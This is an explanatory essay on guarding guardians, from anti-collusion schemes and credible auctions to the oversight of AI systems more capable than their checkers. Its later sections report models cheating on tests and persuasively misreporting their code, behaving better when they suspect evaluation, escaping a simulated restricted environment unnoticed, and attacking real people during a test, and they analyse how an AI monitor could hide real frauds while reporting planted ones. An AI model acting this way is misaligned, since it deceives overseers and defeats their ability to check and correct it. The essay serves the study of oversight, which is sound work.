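A criminal broker could defeat this version by learning both numbers and arranging a bribe only when neither player would win. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore also choose the winning margin at random and keep it secret until the end. They prove that this change prevents every kind of side agreement they consider, and that no other scheme can do so for noticeably less. An earlier scheme by von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) deters collusion at almost no cost, but only if rewards and penalties are unlimited. With limited payments, a scheme of that kind costs at least three-quarters of the amount at stake instead of half.

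Adding guardians lowers the average payment. If three people must all agree to hide the evidence, it falls to about a third of the profit, and if ten must agree, it falls to a tenth.

As a side effect, the game sometimes rewards the developer when the auditor finds damage. Suppose protecting wildlife costs the developer £2m and lowers the chance of damaging evidence from 35% to 10%. Because the game pays the developer about £2.5m on average when such evidence comes out, the protection is worth only about £1.9m to the developer, less than it costs, so the developer does not protect the wildlife. Stapenhurst and Clausen solve this by drawing the numbers to favour the auditor, which raises the average payment by only 1%.

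The players must not be able to prove their numbers to each other, so the regulator gives them fake cards as well as real ones. The players must also look at their own numbers, because if neither did, they would be happy to split the money.

All these devices assume that the offender uses bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study an offender who threatens to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. If the authority inspects after every complaint and at no other time, the offender knows when someone has complained. To protect informants, the authority has to make its response to complaints less predictable, for example by sometimes inspecting without a complaint.

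### When guardians fail together

Guardians can also fail together without any agreement. As an illustration, suppose three guardians each miss a problem one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause makes all three fail, such as a forged document they all rely on or, for AI guardians, a weakness they all have. In the other 98% they fail independently as before. The chance that all three miss the problem is then

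0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A fourth guardian would lower it only to about 2.0%, but halving the shared cause would lower it to 1.1%. Once guardians share a weakness, it is usually better to remove the weakness than to add another guardian.

This complicates Laffont's argument. Guardians who rely on different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake. But for a given chance that somebody finds the truth, bribery is easiest to prevent when either all of the guardians find it or none do. A government should therefore separate its guardians' evidence if it worries mainly about mistakes, and let the evidence overlap if it worries mainly about bribes.

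Adding a second guardian can make it less likely that anyone checks. Suppose there is a theft on one night in five, and checking always reveals it. A guard loses 1 by checking and 8 whenever a theft goes unnoticed. A lone guard always checks, because a guard who didn't would lose 1.6 on average. If two guards share the job without agreeing who will check, each can hope that the other will. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each checks on only three nights in eight, and nobody checks on about 39% of nights. If they also split the blame, so that each loses only 4 when a theft goes unnoticed, a guard who doesn't check loses at most 0.8 on average, so neither checks.

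Several guardians can also block things that ought to happen. Laffont uses work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare a rule that two officials must both approve a project with a rule that either can approve it. If each official wrongly rejects one good project in ten and wrongly approves one bad project in ten, independently, the results are:

| | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|
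| Good projects that go ahead | 81% | 99% |
| Bad projects that go ahead | 1% | 19% |

With these error rates, requiring both approvals is better if approving everything would do more harm than good. This rule suits decisions about public health or security, where mistakes can do great harm. But each additional official with a veto blocks more good projects, and with three officials only about 73% of good projects get through.

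An official who can veto a request can also demand a bribe for approving it. Suppose that a permit's value to different firms is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A single corrupt office would ask for a bribe of 50, and half the firms would pay. If two offices must both approve and each sets its own price, each will ask for about 33. Firms then have to pay 67 in total, and only a third of them apply. The two offices together collect less than the single office would, because neither considers how raising its own price reduces the other's income.

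Laffont attributes this kind of argument to Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. He thinks it misleading to conclude from it that a single regulator is better, because that ignores the government's ability to change what it pays regulators once they no longer act together. The outcome also depends on what each official controls. If two offices must both approve a request, each can charge for its approval, but if either of two inspectors can expose an offence, one inspector's silence is worth less because the other can still report it.

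If official guardians may collude with one another, the government can try to give outsiders a reason to investigate. Laffont and Tirole suggest that this is why some American regulators are not allowed to pay public money to the firms they regulate. A firm that must recover all its costs from its customers passes any inflated costs on to them in higher prices. Customers or journalists then have a reason to investigate, and can ask a court to overrule the agency and punish it. But each customer bears only a small part of the overcharge, so customers may leave this work to others, as voters do.

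As Laffont says, whether better incentives make up for the loss of coordination is an empirical question. Counting reported offences will not answer it, because reports may rise after an inspector is added either because there are more offences or because fewer stay hidden. Ortner and Chassang cite research by Iyer and colleagues on India in the early 1990s, where putting more women into local government led to more reports of crimes against women while the actual number fell.

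## What the schemes still assume: a designer who keeps promises and some honest people

Secret wages deter bribery only while the government keeps them secret, and regulators stay separate only while nobody with the power to merge them wants to. Most proposals for guarding guardians leave someone able to undermine the scheme, and the others have to trust that person not to.

| Proposal | Who remains unguarded | What could go wrong |
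|---|---|---|
| Secret tests of monitors (Rahman) | The owner who gives the instructions and pays | The owner sells the instructions to the monitor |
| Separate regulators (Laffont and Martimort) | The author of the constitution | The author merges the regulators to please the industry |
| Elections (Hurwicz) | The voters | They never learn of the corruption, or do not mind it |
| Rewards that officials lose for abuse (Becker and Stigler) | Whoever reports the abuse | That person takes a bribe to stay silent |
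| A court of high officials (Myerson) | The leader and the officials as a group | They agree to rob the public and share the proceeds |

A scheme ends the regress if the last party would do its part out of self-interest; otherwise it only moves the regress to that party. Voters come fairly close to ending it because they suffer from bad policing. Rahman's owner is a less reliable last party, since cheating the employees would save money. Laffont and Martimort treat separating regulators as itself a commitment against capture, but the separation binds only if the people who set it up cannot easily change it.

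### A designer who can cheat

Mechanism designers usually assume that whoever runs a mechanism will follow its rules. Akbarpour and Li (2020) drop this assumption for auctions in *Credible Auctions*. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because a winner's own bid does not affect the price. But if the bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can charge the winner 99 by claiming that someone else bid 99. The claim is believable because the winner sees only their own bid and the price.

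One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted doing much the same to an elderly customer who trusted him and mailed in high bids. He charged the man his full bid on every lot. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, was furious when she found out.

Akbarpour and Li call a deviation safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules. Let *S* be the auctioneer's promised behavior, *S*′ a deviation, and θ the list of what the object is worth to each bidder. If *o*ᵢ is everything that bidder *i* observes, *S*′ is safe when, for every bidder *i* and every θ, there are some possible values θ′₋ᵢ for the other bidders such that

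*o*ᵢ(*S*′, θ) = *o*ᵢ(*S*, θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ).

An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules. In 1972, Hurwicz described cheating by participants as behavior they could make look legal by misrepresenting their own preferences. The definition of credibility extends this idea to the designer, in this case an auctioneer who misrepresents other people's preferences.

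Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction cannot have all three of the following properties if it also earns as much as any auction could:

- It is static, meaning that each bidder acts only once, without learning what the others have done.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that bidders can do no better than follow their recommended strategy, such as bidding truthfully, whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

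The theorem assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is static and credible, because the winner knows what they should pay. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

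The ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible, but it takes many rounds. The auctioneer could invent bids to push up the price. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the best minimum price for the auctioneer is 50. One bidder drops out at 60. The auctioneer could sell to the other for 60 or invent a bid and ask for 70. The remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so there is a 75% chance of a sale at 70, which earns 52.5 on average. Selling honestly earns more only because the minimum price was set correctly. If the minimum were 20 and the first bidder dropped out at 30, pushing the price to 50 would earn about 36 on average instead of 30.

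Credibility is also easy to lose. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that even the best first-price auction stops being credible if bidders do not know what the object is worth to the seller. In a scaled-up version of their example, each of two bidders values the object at 60 or 120 with equal probability. A seller who has no use for the object should tell both that the minimum price is 60, and a bidder who values it at 120 will then offer 100. But after receiving that offer, the seller can tell the second bidder that the minimum is 120. Half the time the second bidder pays 120, and otherwise the seller accepts the 100, for an average of 110. Bidders who expect this trick bid less, so the seller is worse off for being unable to promise not to use it. Announcing the minimum price publicly solves the problem, unless the seller has already made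 a private deal with a bidder.

Rahman's owner can also make a safe deviation. Friday earns his payment only on days when Robinson monitors, which is one day in ten. On those days, the owner can keep the payment by telling Friday that Robinson had the day off. Because this is usually true, Friday cannot detect any single lie, although months without pay would make him suspicious. Rahman avoids the problem by assuming that instructions are verifiable.

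Akbarpour and Li show that cheating becomes harder when participants can compare notes afterwards, since the auctioneer then needs one story that fits everything they have seen. Robinson and Friday could also compare instructions every evening, after Robinson has reported, without weakening the contract, because they can't work out today's instructions from yesterday's.

Like Hurwicz's legal game, Akbarpour and Li's definition of credibility leaves some things out. They mention that their model excludes an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies of the object to several bidders.

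### Voting rules that survive a vote

Groups can also break a promise legally, by voting to change the rules. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules would survive such a vote. Under rule *s*, a proposal passes if at least *s* people vote for it. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative *s*′, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s*′ to *s*, so the group lacks the votes that *s* requires to replace it.

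In one example, ten voters choose how many votes a change will need to pass, before they know what changes will be proposed. Four voters are cautious, and each has a 1% chance of supporting any given change. The other six are reformers, and each has a 99% chance. Every voter wants the threshold that will most often produce the result they favor. For the reformers, that threshold is four. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so any one reformer has about a two-in-three chance of being among them. If only three people support it, that chance falls just below one half. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters' ideal threshold is eight.

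| Votes needed | Who would change the rule | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten would raise it | No |
| 4 | The four cautious voters would raise it | No |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers would lower it | No |
| 7 | Four would raise it and six would lower it | Yes |
| 8 | The six reformers would lower it | Yes |
| 9 or 10 | All ten would lower it | No |

Simple majority rule, which requires six votes here, does not last. Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters can lower the requirement from three votes to two, and the remaining two can then raise it again.

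A separate rule for amendments can prevent this. If the ten voters needed seven votes to change their voting rule, simple majority would survive, because only six of them want to lower it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has some self-stable pair of rules, one for ordinary business and one for amendments. But something has to protect the amendment rule too. In California, school bonds needed a two-thirds majority, yet voters could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with only 53.4% voting in favor. One could add a third rule for changing the second and a fourth for changing the third, but this repeats the regress of guardians with rules in place of people.

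*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that a separate amendment rule can exist on paper without ever producing a change. If all ten voters had to agree to an amendment, for instance, any voting rule requiring between four and eight votes would last, however unpopular it was with one side. The paper also describes a stricter test by Semih Koray, under which a voting rule must choose itself when used to choose among rules, whatever the voters want. With at least three options, dictatorship is the only rule that treats the options equally, respects unanimous wishes and always passes this test.

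Self-stability can therefore replace trust in whoever wrote a constitution, as long as too few people want to change it. A separation between regulators would last if the legislators who wanted to merge them never had enough votes. But a self-stable rule may be a bad one, as Barbera and Jackson acknowledge. The test also covers only legal changes, so passing it would not have protected a constitution from Sulla's army.

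### When the evidence runs out

Even a designer who always pays as promised needs to know whom to pay, and may have to rely on investigators' reports to find out. Strulovici asks whether a society can learn the truth from "non-ethical" investigators, whose payoffs depend on what people report and never directly on what is true. One example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

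Such investigators can still do honest work if somebody may later prove them wrong. Suppose an experiment has two possible answers that physicists consider equally likely, and each run gives the right one 90% of the time. A physicist who runs it will agree with a later physicist who honestly does the same 82% of the time, because both will be right (81%) or both wrong (1%). A physicist who guesses will agree half the time. If a physicist would need $1 to make up for the effort of running the experiment, a reward of just over $3 for agreement makes it worthwhile.

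The later physicist also needs a reason to be honest, and the next one provides it. This chain need not go on forever, because in Strulovici's scheme investigators stop once the evidence is strong enough in one direction. The designer then rewards those whose reports it supports. Reports that went against earlier opinion earn more if they prove right, much as Ann pays Bob more for a correct "mismatch". Another experiment can always be run, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last.

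A crime leaves a limited amount of evidence, so honesty can unravel from the last investigator back to the first, as it did with the athlete's blood samples. Strulovici calls the loss of evidence "attrition" and states the condition in terms of *F*ₖ, the probability at the start that at least *k* pieces of evidence exist. For any given limits on rewards and penalties, cost of effort and chance of finding evidence, there is a series of minimum values *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃ and so on, all above zero. If

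*F*ₖ < *m*ₖ for any *k*,

no investigator does any work in any equilibrium, and nobody learns anything. If everyone knows that there are at most 1,000 pieces of evidence, *F*₁₀₀₁ is zero, so the condition for failure holds. But if each discovery always leaves at least a fixed chance of another, suitable rewards can make learning possible. Oddly, the limited evidence never actually runs out in the bad case, because nobody bothers to use any of it.

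Real evidence can disappear in other ways. Strulovici's example is the fire that destroyed the German parliament building in 1933, which the Nazis blamed on communists and used to seize emergency powers. The government beheaded the man convicted of starting the fire. All but one of the Nazi stormtroopers who may have been involved died in a purge. A leading historian of the fire argued that the convicted man had acted alone. Until his death, the historian kept a sworn statement by a former stormtrooper that contradicted this. The statement became public in 2019. A reader who trusts neither the historian nor the stormtrooper can't repeat the event to check their claims.

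The result depends on investigators working one after another and on the truth never becoming public by some other route. Two laboratories could instead test their samples at the same time and earn a reward when their results match. But they could also agree to report "guilty" every time. The authority comparing their results might also tip them off about the answer it wanted, so somebody would have to watch the authority.

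### How many honest people are enough

Hurwicz believed that incorruptible intervenors exist, but that voters could sometimes make enforcement work without them. Strulovici's result casts doubt on whether voters can do this when the evidence can run out. Voters rarely see a bribe. They hear about it from officials and journalists, while the people involved may destroy documents or frighten witnesses. If voters think that nobody who passes on the evidence cares about the truth, they have good reason to ignore the reports, and those who began with opposite views of the accused official can keep them.

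The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a few honest people can keep many others honest. If everyone knows that a truthful investigator will eventually report, the designer can judge all the earlier reports against that one. Strulovici adds that even a small chance of such an investigator is enough if rewards and penalties can be raised proportionally to compensate. With a chance of one in twenty, they have to be roughly twenty times as large.

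Other people must also believe in this honesty, because an honest investigator whom nobody trusts does not help check anyone else. Even a dishonest investigator with a good reputation can keep earlier ones honest, at least until people find out. Strulovici suggests that this may be why courts make witnesses swear an oath and physics journals do not.

One experiment suggests how common honest designers are. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, had 48 people play the seller in ten auctions each. The rules set the price at the lower of two bids, but the seller could secretly charge anything up to the higher one and keep the money. Three sellers never overcharged, 22 sometimes did, and 23 always did, though only six always took the maximum. On average, sellers took 60% of the difference between the bids. When new participants played without being told any rule about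 the price, sellers came closer to taking the full difference. Sellers were also more likely to overcharge when the difference was larger. Most people therefore seem to dislike breaking a rule, but will break it for enough money.

The sellers had also taken a simple honesty test, in which they saw a number from 1 to 10 and received half the number they reported, in pounds. Forty-three of the 48 told the truth. In the auctions, those 43 still took an average of about 57% of the difference between the bids. A town that chose its guardians by such a test would have hired nearly everyone, including most of the people who went on to cheat.

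### Handing the promise to a machine

If honest designers are scarce, a computer might carry out the promised rules instead. One cryptographic tool for this is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A bidder combines the bid with a long random number and publishes a scrambled version of the two. Nobody can work out the bid from the scrambled version, and the bidder cannot later open it to show a different bid.

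In a second-price auction, everyone could first publish a sealed bid and then open it in a second round. An auctioneer who learns that the top bid is 100 can no longer invent a bid of 99. But he could have sealed fake bids of 70, 80, 90 and 110 beforehand, and now open only the first three. If the real bids were 100 and 60, this would raise the price from 60 to 90. To prevent this, the auction can require a deposit for each bid and give it to someone other than the auctioneer if the bid stays sealed. With a deposit of more than 30, hiding the bid of 110 costs the auctioneer more than he gains from the higher price.

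*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes research on an auction of this kind, which can be credible, strategy-proof and revenue-maximising. The auction avoids Akbarpour and Li's result partly by adding a second round. The original version used a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, but Chitra and colleagues later showed that any public broadcast channel works. The guarantee depends on how bidders' values are distributed, and Ganesh and Zhang found that it fails for some more complicated sales with several winners.

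Commitments could also help Friday. Each morning the owner could publish both employees' instructions in sealed form, then open them after Robinson reports. The owner could no longer pretend that Robinson had the day off, and a program could make the payments automatically. But the owner could still tell Robinson the answer before Robinson reports.

A program can ensure that a fixed rule operates as written, but not that the information it receives is true. Over fifteen years, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes. According to Strulovici, she worked at the factory that made the cotton swabs they used to collect samples. A program that paid detectives for matching DNA would have followed its rule and paid them for finding a serial killer who did not exist. Unlimited copying of evidence, such as a video, does not help if the original is fake.

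Somebody also controls the machine that runs the scheme. If all messages pass through the auctioneer's computer, he can show each bidder a different list of sealed bids, so the auction needs a channel that everyone can see. A program that chooses Friday's instructions has to store them until evening, and a technician who can read them can sell them. The program, like Hurwicz's tyre-slashing spikes, depends on the honesty of the people who maintain it.

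Finally, designers make mistakes, so they will usually want a way to amend the program. They must then decide who may amend it and how many must agree. If a simple majority can replace the program, a two-thirds rule inside it is no safer than the one in California.

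## Watching a guardian more capable than its watchers

People who understand a program's rules can at least check whether it followed them. Checking is harder when an AI system decides case by case and does so better than they could. A superhuman guardian is an AI system that has power to oversee or govern and outperforms the people meant to check it. It need not outperform them at everything. A system that only audits building contracts is a superhuman guardian if it audits them better than the officials responsible for it can.

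People may have to watch such a system, for example if it awards a city's building contracts and human auditors review its choices. The system may instead be the monitor, for example if human officials award the contracts and the city relies on the system's reports on them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says it is already typical for one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning.

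Either way, the city can reward good conduct only if it can observe some difference between good conduct and bad.

### Conduct that looks the same

Suppose the AI that awards contracts can choose the best builder or one that will buy software from the AI's developer. Favouring the second builder is worth 10 to the AI. Auditors read the file on each award, and the AI receives a reward *R* whenever they approve. If they approve a share *p* of honest awards and a share *q* of self-serving ones, the AI does at least as well by being honest when

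*R*(*p* − *q*) ≥ 10.

Auditors who know a lot about building might approve 90% of honest awards and 40% of self-serving ones, so a reward of 20 is enough. If the AI argues for the favoured builder so well that the auditors approve 89% of self-serving awards, the reward has to be 1,000. If they approve 90% of both, no reward works, because the AI collects it just as often when its awards are self-serving. This is an instance of Rahman's result that payments cannot deter a profitable deviation that never changes a report.

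A more capable AI can reduce the difference between *p* and *q* by writing more persuasive files. It also has more ways to misbehave, and can choose the one that auditors are least likely to notice. Friday's only alternative that looked like work was solitaire, and that was enough to ruin the owner's plan. The owner in Rahman's example also knows everything Friday could do and what Robinson would see in each case, whereas people watching a superhuman guardian may not be able to list its options.

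A good explanation can mislead a checker. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tasks that tempt AI systems to cheat. The grader marked a few solutions as cheating, but the model explained them so convincingly that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported. This discovery was possible because peralice could compare the code with the explanation.

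AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is close to Rahman's idea of detectability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

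凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses any steps the model doesn't write down.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor saw only their actions. Where the protections were weakest, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of all episodes. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

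In one way, an AI monitor is less of a problem than an AI that governs. Rahman argues that a monitor's undetectable deviations do no harm because its reports remain just as useful. But an AI that awards contracts can do harm through the awards themselves, so its undetectable deviations can be as harmful as detectable ones.

### Planted cases for an AI monitor

Rahman's contract tests the monitor with a question whose answer the principal already knows. A city could do this by having an employee submit a false invoice through the usual channels. Planting a violation is often easier than finding one, since Ann only has to take money from the till, while Bob has to count it. The city can therefore test an AI that is much better than its staff at finding fraud, because it can add one false line to 10,000 honest ones and know which line is false.

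However, the staff can plant only frauds they can think of. An AI monitor could report every fraud that a person might have devised and ignore subtler ones, which the city could neither create nor recognise. The city could reuse old frauds that came to light through confessions, but the AI's training data may have included accounts of them. The city could also have another AI system invent the frauds, but it would then have to trust that system.

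The AI must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. How strict this requirement is depends on why the monitor might misreport. Bob is tempted only to skip the counting, so the contract fails only if he can recognise the test before he counts, not if he works out afterwards that Ann took the money.

An AI monitor may be able to check invoices easily but have a reason to protect somebody. It could then check every invoice, report the planted frauds and hide the real ones. The planted frauds therefore have to look real even after a thorough check.

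Suppose half the frauds the AI finds are planted as tests. The AI gains 10 by hiding a real fraud and incurs a penalty for hiding a planted one. It reports every fraud it suspects is a test. The table shows the penalty needed to make it report the others too.

| Planted frauds it suspects | Real frauds it suspects | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| 96% | 96% | 10 |
| 96% | 10% | 225 |
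| All | 10% | No penalty is enough |

An AI monitor's frequent suspicion that it is being tested does not weaken the scheme if the monitor is just as suspicious of real frauds. It would then have good reason to report every fraud, since any of them might be a test.

### What suspicion of tests undermines

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

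Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the company's November 2026 report on the model and objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect this awareness has on behavior.

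In one task designed to tempt AI systems into cheating, Peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days.

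These findings make good laboratory results a weaker reason to trust an AI. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows it is being tested, a good result partly measures how well it recognised the test. The same problem affects any scheme that checks a monitor with artificial cases that look different from its daily work.

Rahman's contract is less exposed to this problem because the planted violation is real. The city's false invoice asks for a payment that nobody owes. The monitor also knows from the start that it will be tested, and only the timing is secret. The 96% figure is how often a model thought about tests during a test. To judge an AI monitor, the city would need to know how much more often the monitor suspects a test when an invoice is planted than when it is not. A very capable AI might notice small differences, for example if the employee who writes the false invoices favours round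 numbers.

Suspecting a test is also different from recognising one. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its suspicion was therefore unreliable, and it did not make the model more careful.

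A city can plant a false invoice and cancel the payment afterwards, but it has to simulate a collapsing bridge or an attempt to seize power. Whether the guardian suspects a test is therefore likely to matter most for the gravest kinds of misconduct.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A city that does not know the right answer might learn it by hearing two capable AI systems argue. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, in the hope that each will expose errors the judge would have missed.

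*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 decisions by human judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

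Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Groups of judges did better, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

An accuracy of 57.6%, though not much better than a coin toss, could still give debaters an incentive to be honest. Suppose the judges are equally accurate whichever side is true. A debater then wins 57.6% of the time when defending the truth and 42.4% when defending a falsehood, a difference of 15.2 percentage points. If lying is worth 10 to the debater, a prize of about 66 for winning makes honesty worthwhile. At the higher accuracy of the weighted votes, a prize of about 33 is enough.

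This calculation relies on an average. If the judges are wrong more often than right about some question even after the debate, the prize rewards lying about it, and a larger prize strengthens the incentive to lie. A capable debater could look for such questions. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that more varied juries might reduce this risk.

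Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A city that replaced its human judges with a small AI to save money could therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found one possible reason for the mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than it did without the critic, and rejected about as many right ones.

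In all three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and once it had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and treated the objection as one more opinion. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism. Because they tested only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation of why some succeeded as a hypothesis. They did not test subjects in which no program can check the answer.

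The experiment suggests that city officials need a critic who knows more than they do, and that they still have to check its objections. If only another AI is capable enough to be the critic, the method also depends on the two AIs not colluding.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to judge whether a report is true. It rewards people when their reports help predict what others will report, which honest reports usually do. It is similar to paying a physicist whose result agrees with a later one, but more elaborate.

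In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to AI, several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer *B* is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer *A*. The model that gave *A* scores

log Pr(*B* | *A*) − log Pr(*B*).

If reading *A* raises the expert's estimate for *B* from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If a misleading *A* lowers the estimate from 20% to 5%, the score is about −1.4. Every model takes both roles with every other model. When they all start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score.

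Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller than the model. It also worked better than asking a model of nearly the same size to judge the answers directly.

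Direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold, which is encouraging for people who expect to be less capable than the models they oversee. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a dishonest one misleads it more.

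The method has limits that matter for a superhuman guardian. It rewards answers that help predict other answers, so it may reward a mistake that all the models share but not a discovery that no other model knows about. In one experiment with four models, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive, although using a smaller expert sometimes avoided this problem.

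The results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

### Chains of overseers

People could also check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a system much more capable than they are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such chains would work.

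Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to find the true answer. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company. They use Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

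They then calculated the best result a chain could achieve. Every step has to succeed, because an overseer that has itself escaped control cannot be trusted to check the next. More steps make each gap smaller but create more chances to fail. In one of their illustrations, the strongest system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Their formula gives these results:

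| Steps | Difference in skill at each step | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here, but they hardly improve on one. Chains help much more when overseers start with a larger advantage. If the opponent has the advantage at equal skill, a single step appears to be best.

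At a total difference of 400 points, the estimated chances of success in the four games were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances fell further as the strongest system became more capable.

These results come from simple games in which models were instructed to deceive, so they are not forecasts for real institutions. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and assumed that success at one does not affect the next. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The calculation still shows why a chain of oversight cannot be more reliable than its individual steps, and why a designer should look for tasks in which the overseer has an advantage.

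A guardian in office also has to be watched repeatedly. If each round of watching has a 1% chance of failing, and a single failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still having control falls to one half after about 69 rounds. With one round a month, that takes less than six years.

### When checking is easier than producing

Weak overseers' best hope is that they can sometimes check work they could never have done. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so an invalid step fails however clever or persuasive its author is.

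A perfect checker approves every valid proof and no invalid one, so *p* − *q* is 1 in the formula for the city's auditors. A reward of 10 is then enough to deter a lie worth 10, however capable the AI becomes. People still have to make sure that the checker is sound and that the AI has proved the statement they care about. For example, a proof that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes doesn't show that it is safe for 60-tonne lorries.

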